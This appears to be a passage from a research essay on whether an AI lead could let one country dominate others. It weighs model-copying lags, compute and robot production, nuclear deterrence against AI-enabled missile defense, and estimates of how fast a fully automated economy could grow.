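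These figures support Ding's expectation of a long delay between a technology's arrival and its full effect. A leader that needed ten years to reorganize its economy around AI would give followers ten years to obtain the same AI and begin reorganizing too. But the figures describe AI that mostly assists people, so they are weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt AGI that could replace whole teams. The Census figures also cannot show whether the United States is adopting AI faster or slower than China. If one country adopted it much faster, the delay would help that country, as it helped the United States against Japan.

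### Whether copying could keep up

People who expect a lead to widen reply that copying happens at human speed, because engineers have to notice an advance, understand it and rebuild it. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster while followers still took three months to copy each result, the leader would make as much progress in those three months as it now makes in two and a half years.

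The record from 2024 to 2026 gives each side some support, because followers kept pace with the leaders but did not catch up. Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models were about two to six months behind the leading models at launch, and that this gap showed no steady trend even though the leading models improved enormously.

But followers would also have AI to help them copy, and that AI would be only a few months behind the leader's. Chinese companies already sell or use software that automates parts of distillation. If AI sped up copying as much as research, the lag would shrink from months to weeks and the gap in ability would stay about the same. Sytsma's economic model has a parameter for how quickly technology spreads, but nobody has measured that speed in an economy where AI does most of the research. Physical technology might spread more slowly than software, because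 a follower that obtained the design of a robot factory would still have to build one.

### Keeping the best systems at home

A leader could also refuse to release its best AI. Raschka notes that companies' private models may have reached his recorded scores before public models did, so the real lag could be longer than the public one.

In 2026, Anthropic partially tested whether withholding a model stops others from catching up. It judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks by itself. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, during which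 they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but it did not stop Zhipu from developing similar abilities.

A government could withhold far more than Anthropic did. Other advanced American models remained on sale during those five months, and Chinese developers could learn from their outputs. Withholding all of these models would make such distillation much harder, but the leader would also lose its foreign customers, its access to foreign factories, and perhaps some of the feedback that improves its models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on users' feedback could help companies with closed models pull ahead.

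The leader would lose least by withholding its best systems if it used them mainly for AI research. A company can run an intelligence explosion in its own data centers without selling anything, so the argument that wide use leads to copying is weak at that stage. The argument becomes stronger when the leader tries to turn better AI into economic growth, because the new robots and machines have to be used outside the laboratory.

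### Equal models, unequal infrastructure

A follower with an equally good model might still not be able to use it as much. A test score measures the ability of a single model, not how many copies a country can run. If two countries had the same AI but one had five times as many equivalent chips, it could run about five times as many AI workers. None of the evidence on model lag addresses this objection, which Sytsma also raises when he separates gaps in capability from gaps in data centers.

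Distillation does not remove the need for computing power, since developers must still train the student model and run it. In November 2026 the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Davidson describes how a company with a brief lead might extend it by buying most of the world's AI computing power, because better algorithms would let it earn more from each chip than its rivals could. A country might do the same, which could turn a lead of a few months in models into a lead of years in infrastructure.

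Followers can also build infrastructure, and some already have more of the kinds industrial growth requires. AsiaOne reports that Beijing is encouraging distillation partly to make AI cheaper to deploy across China's large manufacturing sector. The United States could stay ahead long after China matches its models if growth is limited mainly by a shortage of chips, but if factories and machine tools are scarcer, China might grow faster even with AI that is a few months out of date.

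## The case that nuclear weapons limit what growth can buy

A country whose economy never caught up with the leader's might still keep its independence if it had nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them, including the United States, China and Russia. People who make this argument accept that AI could make one country far richer than the rest, but they doubt that country could force a nuclear-armed rival to give up territory or change its government.

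### Why a poor country can resist a rich one

A country has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate with devastating effect. Countries get it by hardening, moving or hiding their weapons. The United States has bombers as well as missiles in silos and on submarines, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that left one intact could lose many of its cities.

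The size of the two economies has little effect on this threat, and a richer country has more to lose. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an 80,000 Hours interview published in March 2026 that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". He means that the side that cares more about the issue and will accept a higher risk of nuclear war tends to prevail.

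Suppose the leader demanded a province from the follower and thought the dispute had a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. Pressing the demand would make sense only if the province were worth more to the leader than a twentieth of everything it would lose in the war. The follower might accept the same risk, because it would expect further demands if it gave in. But the nuclear threat works only for matters as important as territory or a government's survival, because nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over something like a tariff.

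North Korea is the most extreme case. The American economy is almost 1,000 times larger, a gap that would take ten years to open if two economies started equal and one doubled every year while the other stood still. Yet the United States negotiated on and off for more than twenty years over North Korea's nuclear program without ending it. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, add that North Korea won only limited concessions, such as energy aid, so its weapons have done much more to protect it than to get it what it wants. The effect of those weapons is difficult to isolate, because North Korea was hard to coerce even before its first nuclear test in 2006. Its artillery could already devastate Seoul, and China supported it.

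### Why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) argue in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, published in Foreign Affairs, that nuclear deterrence is the main check on a country that wins the AI race. In their view, AI could give that country great economic and military advantages, but not the power to impose its will on rivals that can still retaliate. To gain that power, the country would have to destroy a rival's entire arsenal, stop the rival from ordering a launch, or intercept its missiles. They think AI could help with each of these but probably not enough.

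Their main reason is that an attacker has to destroy almost all of the defender's nuclear weapons, since even a few surviving weapons would be enough for the defender to retaliate. AI might make submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, but rivals can use decoys, concealment and quieter submarines. Many of these countermeasures are cheap, and a country does not need the best AI to use them. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. AI may even help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks it could act as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective.

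The attacker also could not rehearse, since a realistic test against a rival's forces might look like the start of a war. A president would have to risk the country's cities on a system that had never been tested in real conditions. Even cutting off a rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate automatically. Leaders may also be unwilling to use such an advantage, as the United States was when it alone had nuclear weapons.

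Some people dispute that deterrence holds until an attacker can destroy virtually every warhead. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of a rival's 300 warheads, 30 would remain. Most academic specialists think a leader facing 30 warheads is deterred about as well as one facing 300. But American nuclear policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. If that view is right, growth could weaken deterrence gradually, long before anyone could disarm a rival. Acton and Panda do not try to settle the dispute, because there have been too few nuclear crises to test either view.

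Winter-Levy and Lalwani also make an exception for very fast AI progress, which would endanger deterrence if the leader's advantage grew faster than its rivals could adapt. This might happen if AI took over AI research. Winter-Levy says a leader could keep better intelligence analysis secret, but rivals would see an industrial build-up. An advantage from growth would probably give them more warning, because the leader would have to build so much.

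### How cheap production could erode deterrence

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks growth could remove this limit. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI will be able to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude. A country with a large AI lead could then pay for surveillance and missile defenses on a scale no country can afford today.

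His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defense must spend $10 for every $1 spent on missiles. If the interceptor costs $100,000, the defense spends 10 cents. The table applies these prices to a follower that adds 100 missiles for $100 million. It also includes an interceptor price of $1 million and a case in which the leader fires three interceptors at each missile, since Acton and Panda note that the United States has historically needed several to stop one warhead reliably.

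| Price of one interceptor | Leader's cost with one interceptor per missile | Leader's cost with three per missile |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| $1 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| $100,000 | $10 million | $30 million |

The reversal in Pimpale's example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper. He forecasts a tenfold saving, which would lower the price only to $1 million. At that price, the two sides would spend the same if one interceptor is enough, but the leader would spend three times as much if it needs three.

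But a rich enough leader could win without reversing the ratio. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it needs to spend ten times as much as the follower, and the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's. A leader that produced 99 percent of world output could outspend everyone else 99 to 1. This makes the growth argument stronger than Pimpale's example suggests. However, money alone does not make a defense reliable, and one that stopped 99 percent of 1,000 warheads would still let ten through.

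### Testing the cost savings

Pimpale bases his forecast on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on sales and administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 percent on making and launching their products. If AI made all the research, sales and administration free but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold cut in total costs would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 percent, and a hundredfold cut would require them to fall by about 97 or 98 percent.

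Some of that is plausible, because production costs include engineers' salaries and parts that are expensive mainly because they are hard to design and test. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But these two companies build in small numbers. A country making tens of thousands of identical interceptors would already be spreading the design cost over many units, so AI would save less on each one. Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics. That might be true of a tenfold saving, but a hundredfold saving probably would require such progress, so his example is more convincing as part of an industrial explosion than without one.

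Golden Dome, President Trump's plan for a national missile defense, gives a better idea of the starting price. In May 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The largest item is a fleet of 7,800 interceptors in orbit, at an average of $22 million each. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the whole fleet could engage only ten missiles at once. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* explains that satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so very few are near any one launch site when a missile takes off.

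The fleet therefore needs 780 interceptors for each missile it can engage at the same time. Even at Pimpale's price of $100,000 each, they would cost $78 million, far more than a $1 million missile. But $1 million is too low a price for an intercontinental missile with a nuclear warhead, which costs many times the roughly $1 million to $2 million that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates for Iran's ballistic missiles. If the follower paid $100 million per missile, a leader paying $100,000 per interceptor would spend slightly less than the follower. If interceptors cost a tenth of the CBO's price, the leader would still spend about 17 times as much as the follower.

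Past savings on launch suggest why one cheap input may not be enough. C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors not launch analysts say* (2025) recounts that studies from 2004 and 2012 assumed launch would cost about $10,000 a pound, which made up some 40 percent of their totals. The CBO now assumes $500 a kilogram, roughly 40 times less, and launch accounts for under 5 percent. The total cost per interceptor in orbit fell much less, from between $200 million and $415 million in the older studies to about $95 million, and most of that is now the interceptor itself. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the economists' point about weak links.

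### Testing the build times

Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the longer version of his argument, that the leader would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. He proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived an attack. At the CBO's price, these would cost $2.2 trillion, and since each lasts about five years, replacing them would cost another $440 billion a year. A tenfold saving would reduce that to $44 billion a year, which a superpower could afford. At the CBO's ratio of interceptors to missiles, the fleet could engage about 130 missiles at once.

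Building 100,000 interceptors in two to five years means making 20,000 to 50,000 a year. The CBO's much smaller fleet needs about 1,600 a year to replace those that wear out. An industry that started at that rate and doubled its output every year would take about four years to reach 20,000 a year and about five to reach 50,000. Pimpale's schedule is therefore too short for an economy that doubles yearly, unless the leader began with far more factories. He also acknowledges that the speed at which people can run experiments would eventually limit research.

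Current plans are much slower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due in 2028, would mostly connect existing defenses, and that a second stage using new technology is due in 2035. Companies will begin flight tests of space-based interceptors in 2027. The program also depends on politicians and budgets. Defense One (2026) reported that its head, General Michael Guetlein, told lawmakers the Pentagon would not produce interceptors designed to hit missiles soon after launch if it could not do so affordably. In November, Senate appropriators cut Trump's $17 billion request for the program (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

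Pimpale's calculation also assumes that the follower's costs stay the same while the leader's fall. He puts the current American lead in AI at about seven months, much less than the years he allows for construction. A follower that obtained similar AI seven months later could make its own weapons more cheaply too. If both sides' costs fell tenfold, the leader's $10 million interceptor would cost $1 million, the follower's $1 million missile would cost $100,000, and the ratio would still be 10 to 1. Pimpale's case therefore depends more on one country's lead growing than on the exact price of an interceptor. He expects the lead to grow because companies will guard their secrets better and stronger AI will speed up its own development.

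### What the follower could do

A follower's simplest response to missile defense is to build more weapons. China had just over 200 warheads in 2019 and just over 600 in 2024, and American officials expect it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Pimpale replies that a leader with a favorable cost-exchange ratio could counter each new missile for less than the missile cost to build. But until the leader has such a ratio, expansion favors the follower. The CBO thinks Russia or China could overwhelm the hypothetical defense it studied with the missiles they already have.

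The United States would also have trouble winning a competition in warheads. Its official goal is to make 80 plutonium cores a year, but its only working production site has recently made fewer than ten. Acton and Panda think a major expansion of nuclear production would take decades even with unlimited money. Full automation might shorten that, and missile interceptors do not need plutonium, so this bottleneck does not rule out Pimpale's scenario. Still, a country can lead in AI and be slow to build what it needs for a nuclear competition.

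A follower could also change how it would retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that governments might let more people order a launch, or build systems that retaliate automatically. They also imagine a weak state threatening to wreck the climate by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defense could stop. Such measures could preserve deterrence, but they would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Pimpale adds that the follower might try to sabotage the leader's AI before the gap became too large, or might seek a treaty, though he doubts the leader would sign one that mainly helped its rival.

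Growth therefore threatens small arsenals much sooner than large ones. North Korea's arsenal is the best example of nuclear weapons offsetting an opponent's wealth, but it may also be the first that a richer opponent could overcome. The CBO designed its system to stop a limited attack by a country like North Korea. Winter-Levy mentions a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defense that might block North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not Russia's. Both sums are enormous today, but the United States could easily afford either if its economy grew tenfold.

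### What deterrence does not protect

Even a secure arsenal protects only what its owner would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. Following OpenAI, they define AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks, regardless of cost. A country that had AGI first might start more proxy wars and win them much more easily, while avoiding direct attacks on nuclear powers. If China were that country, the United States could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

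Such wars might still be hard to win. Winter-Levy notes that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its overwhelming technological superiority. Nuclear weapons are also a poor tool for making others submit. Ukraine, for example, has kept fighting despite Russian nuclear threats. A leader that wanted to dominate countries without nuclear weapons would need conventional forces and economic pressure, and growth could provide plenty of both.

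Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and more than thirty rely on an American promise to defend them. That promise is less believable than a threat to retaliate for an attack on the United States itself, because keeping it could lead to the destruction of American cities. Acton and Panda report growing doubts among allies and more interest in acquiring nuclear weapons than at any time since the Cold War. If a leading country began to dominate its neighbors, some of them might build nuclear weapons. There might then be fewer countries it could safely coerce, although the world would be more dangerous.

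Deterrence offers even less protection in trade. Suppose the leader's automated factories could undersell every manufacturer in a nuclear-armed follower. The follower could ban the leader's goods at home, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war to make Brazil or Indonesia buy its robots instead. Those countries would probably also adopt the leader's technical standards so that their machines could share parts and software. The follower's companies would then have to meet standards they had no part in setting or lose still more customers.

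The same applies to much of what a leader might do in space. The follower's threat to use nuclear weapons would be hard to believe if the leader were only mining asteroids, but it might be credible if the leader were deploying enough interceptors to neutralize the follower's arsenal. However, the same rockets and factories could serve both purposes, and the leader could expand gradually. The follower might never see a single step worth risking war over, even if the steps together left it permanently behind.

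Whether deterrence prevents dominance thus depends on what dominance means. If a follower can still destroy the leader's cities, the leader cannot achieve complete world domination and so lacks a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. But the leader could have a decisive economic advantage in Sytsma's sense and make most of the world's important economic decisions. It could also use its wealth to keep working on defenses against the follower's remaining weapons.

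### Signs that the limit is weakening

The most direct evidence that Pimpale's reversal had begun would be contract prices at which stopping an additional missile costs less than building one, counting every interceptor needed. Successful tests against many missiles and decoys at once would be stronger evidence than tests against one missile. So would factories making tens of thousands of interceptors a year, or an official decision to extend Golden Dome from limited attacks to the full Russian or Chinese arsenal. In September 2026, Guetlein said that the program's priorities were defending against an attack on U.S. leadership and an attack by a rogue state.

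A longer lag between the leader and its rivals would be another warning sign. If a rival's AI for engineering fell years behind, the leader might finish a large defense before the rival could make its own weapons cheaper. That outcome would be much less likely if the lag stayed at several months.

Rivals' behavior would also indicate how confident they are in their ability to retaliate. Horowitz (2026) finds that the more confident nuclear states are in that ability, the less likely they seem to be to use AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. If Russia or China automated retaliation or gave junior commanders authority to launch, that would suggest they were losing confidence. Their doubts could be mistaken, and such misjudgments have become more likely because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

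Better intelligence analysis would be much harder to detect than factories or satellites. A leader might learn to find its rival's hidden weapons without building anything the rival could see.

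## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

A two-year head start matters little at today's growth rates but a great deal if output doubles every year. The case for dominance through growth therefore depends heavily on how fast an economy could grow once machines did all the work. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, but several people who have calculated how fast a fully automated economy could grow think its output could double every year or two.

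### Why a fixed workforce limits growth

If a workshop has ten tailors and ten sewing machines, an eleventh machine adds almost nothing. The same is true, less strictly, of a whole economy. Economists often model output as proportional to capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) raised to the power of one-third, times labor raised to the power of two-thirds. In this model, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The larger stock also costs twice as much to maintain, so eventually all investment goes into replacing what wears out. After that, output per worker can rise only through better technology.

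If factories could make workers as well as machines, this limit would disappear. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* treats this as strong evidence for much faster growth, because it follows from one of the most compelling theories of economic growth. But it warns that something besides labor may also be limiting growth today, and that new bottlenecks might appear soon after AI replaces human workers.

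### How fast an economy can reproduce itself

Binder bases his estimate on input-output tables, in which the US government lists what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, gives the electricity and ore that go into each dollar's worth of aluminum. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

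In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts (first part revised May 2026), Binder combines the 2017 tables for 398 sectors with figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly that equipment wears out. He then calculates the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

An economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. Suppose it makes $100 worth of goods a year and uses up $50 worth as materials and energy. It owns $60 worth of machines, and $6 worth of them wear out each year. That leaves $44 to spend on additional machines, so the stock grows at 44/60, or about 73 percent a year. In general:

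g = (1 − a)/b − d

Here *a* is the share of output that production uses up, *b* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. In the example *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.1, which gives a growth rate *g* of about 0.73. If new machines start work immediately, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.95 years.

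With many sectors, each number becomes a table:

x = Ax + gBx + Dx

The list *x* gives the output of every sector. That output has to cover the materials other sectors use up (*Ax*), the new equipment they need to grow (*gBx*) and replacements for what wears out (*Dx*). Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the largest *g*. Compared with today's economy, construction rises from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, while the shares of consumer goods and services fall.

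### What slows an automated economy down

Binder starts with an economy in which labor costs nothing, then adds one obstacle at a time. The table shows his results for factories that keep their current hours and for those that run around the clock except during maintenance.

| Obstacles, each added to those above | Growth rate at current hours | Doubling time | Growth rate around the clock | Doubling time |
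|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labor) | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Doubled mining costs | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Robots have little effect on the growth rate because Binder expects them to be cheap. He assumes a $30,000 robot body can do $30-an-hour work almost continuously. That work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the body pays for itself in six weeks. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing power, the around-the-clock rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46. That difference would matter a great deal in a contest between countries, although Binder wrote in August that a tenfold increase in these costs would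 not affect growth significantly. If two economies started at the same size, the one growing at 0.79 would be about 27 times as large after ten years as the one growing at 0.46.

Metals also have a small effect. Binder estimates that even after several doublings, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need only two to three times as much equipment per ton as now. Fossil fuels are a bigger problem. Building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity at the costs Binder projects for 2030, its growth rate before delays and consumption would be 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder has since agreed that four hours of storage would not be enough.

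The table assumes only that mining costs double, which is more optimistic than assuming a full switch to solar power. If delays and consumption reduced the solar economy's growth by about the same proportions, it would grow at a rate of roughly 0.2 per year, and output would double about every three and a half years. That is below the usual threshold for explosive growth but still many times faster than growth today.

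Construction delays slow growth because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Builders buy materials gradually, so the average delay between buying materials and starting production is about half the construction time. If equipment arrived within about five weeks, Binder's model gives a growth rate of 0.70 when factories take six months to build and 0.59 when they take two years. If two countries started with equal output and differed only in these construction times, the faster builder would have three times the output of the slower one after ten years.

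Consumption slows growth more than any other obstacle in the table. In the standard economic model Binder uses, people give up some consumption now to have more later, but they reinvest only a little over half of what they could. Governments competing for power might reinvest more. In his example, two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.80, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first has about twice the output of the second. A country could therefore gain a large lead without better AI if its government could make people postpone consumption.

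These estimates hold technology fixed, apart from the AI and robots that replace workers. Binder thinks rearranging existing production methods to suit cheap labor could shorten the doubling time to four to eight months, before allowing for consumption. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he designs a solar power system that lasts one year instead of 25 and uses as little material as possible. With storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines, it would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to build it, compared with about a year for today's panels. Energy would then no longer stop an economy from doubling in weeks. But the design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and other industries might not be able to grow that fast.

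### Starting from today's economy

A country could not reach these rates as soon as it had AGI, because its existing industries make too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder models the transition with a simplified, 71-sector version of the tables. An imaginary planner decides which industries to expand first but cannot let consumption fall below today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because these industries are small compared with what the automated economy needs. Electricity takes longest to expand, because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital.

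Binder uses electricity as a rough measure of the whole economy, since everything else depends on it. If the planner reinvests up to half of output and new equipment takes six months to start operating, electricity generation first doubles after 4.3 years. That is average growth of about 17 percent a year, well below the explosive threshold. The leader's economy would grow at an unprecedented pace, but a follower two years behind would still have time to respond before the gap became large.

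The real change could take longer, because no country has a planner who knows what every industry needs. The model also assumes that capable robots already exist and that investors start moving money at once. But the change would be shorter if a country had already automated much of its industry before AGI arrived.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Rose Hadshar made an earlier estimate in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect growth to speed up even before there are many robots, because AI could direct human workers. People would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor and advise them and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, assuming that workers become twice as productive, better organization triples firms' productivity, and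 the number of manual workers doubles as office workers lose their jobs.

Multiplying these gains probably gives too high a figure. The best firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers, so the estimate may count some gains twice. The extra workers would also have to share the existing machines. Under the formula economists often use, four times as much effective labor with the same capital raises output only about 2.5-fold. Tripling that for better organization gives about 7.5-fold.

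Even a smaller gain would be enormous. Using AI to direct workers requires phones and access to a good model but no new robots, so a country with many manual workers and a model a few months old might gain more than the country that leads in AI.

In the second stage, robots build more robots without human help. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robots' first doubling time by comparing the value that American factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. The note gives these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion for 2022, but both figures must be in trillions. Manufacturing output was $2.67 trillion that year, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series. Hotels and other lodging alone had $579 billion in fixed assets, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the Bureau's figures, so manufacturing cannot have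 had only $5.4 billion. A total of $5.4 trillion is plausible, since it would be 16 percent of the $33.7 trillion listed for all private nonresidential assets in the Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*.

The error does not affect their result, because they use only the ratio of the two numbers. At $2.6 trillion a year, factories would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because robots could work at night and AI could manage factories better. Unlike Binder's tables, their method leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the factories. They also calculate that a humanoid robot would pay for its own construction in about a year, but they conclude more cautiously that the first doublings might take a few years.

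After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production. If the cost of a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. In the third stage, very small machines might double in days or weeks. They base this on animals. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that such fast reproduction is physically possible, although these animals do not make steel or computer chips.

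### How many robots factories could make

Existing factories make few of the robots this growth would require. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Production of humanoids was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work in factories, was doubling only about every eight years.

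Denain and Rivière then ask how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. For humanoids, the main obstacle is the supply of precision reducers, sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Current production of suitable reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none went to other uses. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surged.

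Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and they consider 5 to 10 million plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A robot that worked around the clock would work about as many hours as four people, so 10 million robots as capable as people could do the work of some 40 million people, about three times the number who work in American manufacturing.

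These figures broadly agree with Binder's model, in which the United States has more than 20 million robots after about four years. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that build other robots and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Their report is therefore good evidence that the first few years would be slow by the standards of an industrial explosion, but they do not test how fast robots could multiply later.

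The report also gives a reason to think that the United States could have better AI than China and still depend on it for the robots that AI needs for physical work. A new factory can open in six to nine months in China but usually takes two years or more in Western countries, although converting an American car factory might take six to ten months. China's robot makers, parts suppliers and customers are also close together, which helps them improve designs quickly.

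### Whether chips would hold everything back

Robots also need computing power, and some readers of Binder's series think advanced chips will probably be the main bottleneck. Chip factories are among the most complex ever built, and they depend on equipment that very few companies can make. If suppliers cannot expand quickly, more money may not help much.

Binder replied that chips would be a small part of the automated economy. Data centers make up only 0.5 percent of output in his fastest-growing mix, so the economy could afford to build chip factories early to make up for long delays. But an input that accounts for a small share of costs can still severely limit growth if nothing can replace it. His tables include the cost of chip-making capital, but not the difficulty of training new suppliers or getting a new process to work. He later conceded that chips and robots might limit growth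 more than energy or raw materials, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyze.

Better software would ease a shortage of chips. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year. At that pace, the same chips could run twice as many AI workers each year. If chip production also doubled every two years, the number of AI workers could rise about 2.8-fold a year. By comparison, output in Binder's around-the-clock economy grows about 1.8-fold a year once his model includes delays. Robots might eventually take over building and running chip factories, a loop that Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes, but they would need enough chips to get started. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to slow the first few years of growth than to stop it, and it would help whichever country already had the most chips.

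### Work that AI cannot do

Someone who reposted an interview about Binder's series (in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accompanying Moorhouse 2026) commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says little about how likely it is. Economists doubt that one is likely mainly because they do not expect AI to do all the work. Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 1 percent to American output over ten years. Estimates like his depend on how much work AI takes over and how much that saves. If AI did 5 percent of all work and cut the cost of that work by 20 percent, total costs would fall by 1 percent.

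Binder objects that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI would stay as capable as it was in 2023. We can infer little from Acemoglu's estimate about an economy in which AI can do everything, or from Binder's about one in which it can't. Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, but calls this a question about technology, not economics.

The tasks AI could not do would limit output. Suppose every product needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, and people whose jobs AI takes over move to the jobs that remain. If a fifth of all work still needs people, five times as many people can do it as before. Output can then rise fivefold before a shortage of workers limits it again.

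| Share of work that still needs people | Largest possible rise in output | Time to reach it if output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2-fold | 1 year |
| 20 percent | 5-fold | 2.3 years |
| 5 percent | 20-fold | 4.3 years |
| 1 percent | 100-fold | 6.6 years |

Binder uses the 5 percent case to argue that weak links are not a serious obstacle, because by the time the economy had grown 20-fold, AI could probably do the remaining work too. He adds that an automated industrial economy does not need AI to replace doctors or babysitters. But the limit could be much lower if the remaining jobs required rare skills, since a truck driver who lost his job to AI could not quickly become an engineer who repairs chip-making equipment.

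Weak links would limit how large the leader's economy could become, but they would not necessarily close the gap with the follower. If the leader could automate 95 percent of its work and an equally large follower could automate only 80 percent, the leader would produce four times as much. If both could automate the same share, population would matter again, and China has about four times as many people as the United States.

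### Regulation, resources and demand

Governments could also keep robots out of many jobs or block the building of mines, factories and power plants. Binder thinks such rules would slow an industrial explosion but not prevent one, because countries that allowed it would become vastly richer and others would be tempted to follow. He regards a few years' delay as minor, since nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for the world as a whole, but in a race between two countries, regulation might decide which one gets explosive growth first. If output doubled every year, a three-year delay in one country would leave it with an eighth of the other's output.

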